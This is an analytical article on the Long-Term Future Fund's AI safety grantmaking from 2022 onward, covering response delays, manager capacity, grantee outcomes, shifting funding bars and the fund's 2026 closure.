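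Another reader, who mostly supported work on present-day poverty, said his own organisation could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda for $100,000, the amount that funded one person's six months of AI safety work. He still thanked the managers for explaining their choices. After FTX collapsed, Habryka himself was unsure about the rule, and thought it might be right to pay much less and lose some talented people.

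### Gaps and errors in the list

The list leaves out rejected applicants, so it cannot show whether the people the fund paid were better than those it turned away, or whether standards changed during the year. It also leaves out the 52 grantees who wanted no public report. These are separate from the about 70 entries marked "Anonymous" over the same sixteen months, each of which gives an amount and a description. Later reports distinguish the two groups more clearly. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, counted 25 anonymised grantees and 13 with no public report over the following eleven months.

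A one-line entry can also leave a grant's purpose unclear. Jay Bailey received $79,120 "for work in ML for AI Safety". The table counts this as research, but it could easily have included study. The list also doesn't include results or show whether every project went ahead. The fund later added a note to its July 2021 report that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks had not taken up a $10,000 grant for a competition to measure wellbeing, but the 2022 entries have no such notes.

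The late report gives two different amounts for some grants. A retreat for winners of a contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, cost $54,543 according to Bergal's explanation and $72,000 according to the list. Solomon Sia's grant for work on American prediction market rules was $71,000 in one place and $138,000 in the other. Using the lower figures would reduce the 2022 total by about 1 percent, so the errors hardly affect the table. Sia's work is also described differently, as "providing consultation and recommendations" on regulation in Zhang's explanation and as lobbying the regulator to legalise prediction markets in the list.

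## What managers, applicants and later follow-up say about the results

In August 2023, when she announced she was stepping down as chair, Bergal gave the fullest account of how the fund had coped with its growth. She thought it had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications multiplied. EA Funds had hoped to answer most applicants within 21 days, but the fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though she warned that this figure was very unstable.

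### Late answers

A few very late answers can produce a gap like this between the mean and the median. If ten applicants hear back after 14, 18, 21, 25, 28, 30, 33, 36, 150 and 185 days, the median wait is 29 days and the mean is 54. Without the two longest waits, the mean would fall by about 28 days and the median by less than three.

The mean and median may also differ because they cover different periods. Bergal wrote that the fund had been especially unreliable since FTX collapsed, and the mean includes several months after the collapse that the median leaves out. She also didn't say whether the median counts desk rejections. If it does, and those applicants got quick answers, the typical wait for a full evaluation was longer than 29 days.

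Some applicants waited much longer. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's late payout report, one person wrote that they had applied at the end of April 2023 and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. A manager apologised for missing the emails. Another commenter had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know that the fund had put some of its weaker grants on hold, and who suspected theirs was among them.

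The sister infrastructure fund had similar trouble. A psychotherapist asked it for money to treat people who couldn't afford therapy. An automatic message promised a decision before the 24 November deadline, so the psychotherapist stopped taking new clients. No decision came by then, and Parikh apologised on 5 December.

People with bad experiences are more likely to post about them, so these cases don't show how common long delays were. In a reply in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, EA Funds objected to being singled out, saying that other grantmakers were as slow or slower. That may be true, but it doesn't help applicants who planned around a promised date. One critic pointed out that the LTFF still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website, and two managers agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations. Bergal changed the application form to warn applicants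 that the fund might miss their deadlines and to suggest that they also apply elsewhere.

EA Funds also gave more flattering figures for all its funds together, with a mean response time of 25 days and a median of 20 for applications from the previous 90 days. But nobody who applied in that period could have waited longer than 90 days, so the figures leave out the longer waits that people were complaining about.

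### Part-time managers and a busy chair

Bergal blamed the delays mainly on a structure in which everyone had another job. The fund asked managers for at least five hours a week, but they often worked less. Nobody formally managed them, so she couldn't count on anyone, including herself, to keep the regular hours that rolling applications required. Decisions also became harder after FTX collapsed, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

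Much of the remaining work fell to the chair, Bergal, who assigned and double-checked applications and tracked the deadlines. New managers needed more of her time, and managers kept leaving. She hadn't increased her hours, partly because she had agreed on a limit with Open Philanthropy. Managers also discussed grants with each other less, which she described as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

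A commenter suggested hiring people with less expertise. Bergal replied that weaker evaluators sometimes turned down what she thought were very good applications, or missed serious problems. She often couldn't tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she read the whole application herself, which made the bottleneck worse. Someone from SoGive, a charity research group, said junior staff had worked well in its grants programme. Parikh doubted the method would scale, since SoGive had about 26 applicants and the LTFF had about 1,000 a year.

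The commenter who had suggested hiring less expert people also asked why the FTX Future Fund and Manifund, an online funding platform, had found regrantors so easily. Bergal answered that regrantors choose the grants that excite them and work when they like, while LTFF managers have to work through whatever applications come in. Adam Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal thought the LTFF could switch to regranting, which might be easier to sustain, but it would probably miss good projects that now arrived through its application form.

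Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought the shortage of time also affected who got money. Managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to succeed. The fund easily found people within effective altruism but was less likely to notice promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets took longer to evaluate, so the fund favoured individuals. Kagan wanted full-time managers, even if they had less expertise. She decided not to return partly because she distrusted a system that moved money within existing social circles with little supervision.

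Her account fits the grants list, which is mostly small grants to individuals. But the fund had chosen to specialise in such grants well before it became so busy, so the list can't show how much of the pattern came from lack of time. Testing her point about known applicants would require data on rejected applicants. Still, she saw the decisions from the inside, so her testimony is the best evidence on this question.

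Bergal still believed the fund had done good overall. She mentioned grants to MATS, Manifold, the AI safety video maker Robert Miles and several researchers as ones that stood out, and she had no particular reason to think grant quality had declined. But she gave no measurements, and she was judging a fund she had chaired.

### Is independent research a trap?

In June 2021, a commenter on EA Funds' announcement of rolling applications complained that LTFF managers had no good reason to be so sceptical of independent researchers. Habryka denied that they were and said he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many. But he thought working alone was "a pretty big trap" for some people, who could waste their talents and have a bad time. Vollmer believed the fund's highest-rated grant had gone to an independent researcher. The fund only wanted to avoid paying people to work alone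 when they might do much better in an organisation.

The commenter answered that applicants know far more than a busy grantmaker about their own psychology, their research interests and the places that might suit them. Grantmakers should also doubt their own judgement, the commenter said, because they get poor feedback on their decisions and a lot of deference from people who want money. The commenter added that if the managers worried about wasted talent, they should worry more about graduate school, which lasts five to ten times as long.

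Habryka said he was indeed more hesitant about graduate school, though he noted that many people leave a PhD that doesn't suit them. He was fairly confident that the fund paid for many fewer degrees than independent projects. The later list supports this, with 64 grants in 2022 for AI safety research, some to small teams, and 16 for degrees. The two nearly agreed on one practical idea, telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. Habryka thought the fund had already done this a few times.

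Some people who tried independent research later described the problems he had in mind. In a 2024 MATS survey of its former scholars, one called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful. However, they could only have learned this by trying it. A funder may have an advantage because it sees many people try, but it can learn which kinds of applicants cope only if it follows up on its grantees.

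### What became of the grantees

The commenter's evidence came from an outside review published that month. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, assessed 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He briefly searched the web for each grantee and judged the project against its own aims. He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

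Sempere judged that six grants had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, three had disappointed and three had failed. He found too little information on the other six. So 48 percent of the grants met or beat expectations, or 65 percent of the 17 he could judge. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to the share of the money that went to the successful grants. He followed up on some grantees with little online and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

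This is a useful baseline, but it can't replace a study of the boom, because only one of the grants he reviewed was for upskilling and the fund made at least 30 such grants in 2022. He also noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to succeed, which isn't encouraging for grants that pay people to enter a new field.

In 2023, a reader asked how many recipients of upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund was evaluating its past grants and hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias and to share results within a few months. Informal checks had suggested that the grants were often useful. The fund does not appear to have published the study. EA Funds cited no such results when it launched a successor to the LTFF in 2026, although it called the old fund "highly impactful" and counted more than 820 grants worth just under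 $35 million since 2017.

The closest substitute is a check by one EA Forum commenter, who spent about twenty minutes looking up roughly 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. At least 14 were doing relevant work, and the commenter couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all such grantees doing relevant work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 90 percent. Someone else replied that LTFF grantees were the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so they were the least likely to end up without a useful role in the field.

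The fund supported MATS in 2022. A MATS survey covered its first four programmes, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people, or 46 percent, replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on making AI more capable, though two others doing such work replied too late to be included in the statistics.

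The combined figure of 78 percent covers only the alumni who replied, and more than half didn't. If none of those who didn't reply were still working on alignment, the true figure would be 36 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 90 percent. The true figure is likely to be below 78 percent, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

A newer MATS survey is less helpful. It got 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from recent groups. A January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, put the total number of alumni at 446. In every group in the results table, at least 83 percent of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but at least half also appeared to work at a frontier AI company, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors. The table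 starts with the summer 2023 group, so it leaves out everyone from 2022. MATS advised treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The fund's own success stories are more detailed, but the managers chose them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues picked several grants from May 2023 to March 2024 that they thought donors would find interesting. Gabriel Mukobi, who got $40,680 towards a master's degree, published several papers, was accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to and graduated early, leaving some of the money unspent. Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team published work on finding interpretable features inside language models. A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft of their report objected that similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang included the objection and said he lacked the expertise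 to judge it.

Managers sometimes expressed doubts about their own successes. In a 2023 note included in Bergal and colleagues' report, Zhang wrote that he had become less sure about the $200,000 grant to Manifold because the money had become much harder to replace since FTX collapsed. In the same report, Habryka called the grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner probably among the fund's best in recent years, even though he had expected Turner's research directions to lead nowhere. These notes are more credible than simple praise because they show managers changing their minds, but we can't tell from them how the typical grant turned out.

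### Borderline applications once money was short

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published made-up examples to show donors what it would pay for at different levels of funding. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score. He and Zhang then picked some at random from each level, and Zhang altered and blended them to hide the applicants' identities. On the fund's scale from −5 to +5, its funding bar was 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023.

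| Bar | When it applied | Example that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | August 2023 | A physics PhD student moving into AI safety: $7,500 for four months |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | A recent machine learning master's graduate working with a senior researcher: $75,000 for nine months |
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | A computer science PhD graduate trying a new research area after an upskilling grant without substantial results: $85,000 for a year |
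| Below 2.0 | Never | A junior software engineer continuing alignment research, with some upskilling: $40,000 for six months |

Zhang also described a common kind of early-career application, in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to do research, take a course or read about catastrophic risks. The applicant shows some commitment and above-average ability but nothing exceptional, and the managers don't find the specific proposal compelling. Zhang thought the median application like this would have fallen just above the funding bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. So during the boom the fund probably supported many promising beginners whom it would have turned away a few months later.

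By November 2023, the made-up examples of narrow rejections included a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 to move into AI safety at half his old salary, and a researcher who wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models and whose previous LTFF grant had gone fairly well. By contrast, the person in the table's $85,000 example could still have qualified for another grant before November 2022, even though their first had produced little.

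The share of applications the fund paid for also fell. Zhang and colleagues reported 825 applications and 141 paid grants for the eleven months to March 2024, or 17 percent, down from 28 percent over the previous sixteen months. By the end of that period, the fund had lowered its bar to around its early 2023 level. A later list of borderline cases from the Long-Term Future Fund still includes several applicants with published research, such as one asking for $60,000 to spend six months studying deception in language models. The fund didn't say which cases it had accepted, and a commenter complained that this made the list hard to use.

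### A fair comparison group

Measuring whether the grants made a difference would require comparing grantees with similar people who didn't get the money. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has argued that without the program, a junior researcher would realistically have to find funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He also pointed out that MATS accepts only about 15 percent of applicants and rejects many very capable researchers and engineers. The best of these would make a good comparison group for MATS, and the same approach could work for the LTFF.

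The fund's rising bar created an unusually good opportunity to compare applicants with similar scores who did and didn't get grants. Applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 generally got money before November 2022 but generally not afterwards, and the managers scored applications most carefully when they were close to the bar. A researcher could contact both groups and ask what they were doing three years later.

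Such a study would be imperfect, because some rejected applicants found other funders and the job market changed between the two periods. It would also be small. If 28 percent of the grants from before the change fell below the new bar, as the fund estimated, that is only about 60 people. With 60 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a difference of 25 percentage points in how many were still working in the field. It would still be much better evidence than any of the surveys.

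The answer might also be out of date as a guide to new grants, because people who spent six months studying in 2022 entered an easier job market. In late 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that AI safety organisations had become extremely selective and that AI automation was raising the standard further.

### Back to rounds, then closure

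The Long-Term Future Fund tried returning to grant rounds in early 2025. It hoped to reconsider its funding bar as the funding environment changed, give donors clearer feedback on what their money achieved, and offer applicants predictable response times. People who applied by 15 February would hear back by 31 March and should get their money by the end of April. The form stayed open, but the fund would hold late applications for the next round, probably a few months later. The fund kept a fast track for urgent requests, with a substantially higher bar.

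Someone who applied on the last day could wait 44 days for an answer, longer than the 29-day median under rolling applications, so the change promised more certainty rather than more speed. Some applicants like deadlines for other reasons. One commenter argued that people put off applying when they can do it at any time, and that rejected applicants find it easier to try again when there is an obvious next round.

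When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in 2026, it didn't mention how the trial had gone. Parikh wrote that many other funders now made the kinds of grants that few others had once made, and that he and the other managers had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants he found most exciting had also caused legal difficulties for CEA, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform. It plans to hold a round about every three months and takes applications in between.

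About $0.9 million more would go to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It has a full-time head, as Kagan had recommended for the LTFF, although Parikh still thinks that people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations judge grants better. The new fund again accepts applications at any time. EA Funds hasn't set a target response time for it, but says it will publish the actual response times in a quarterly report.
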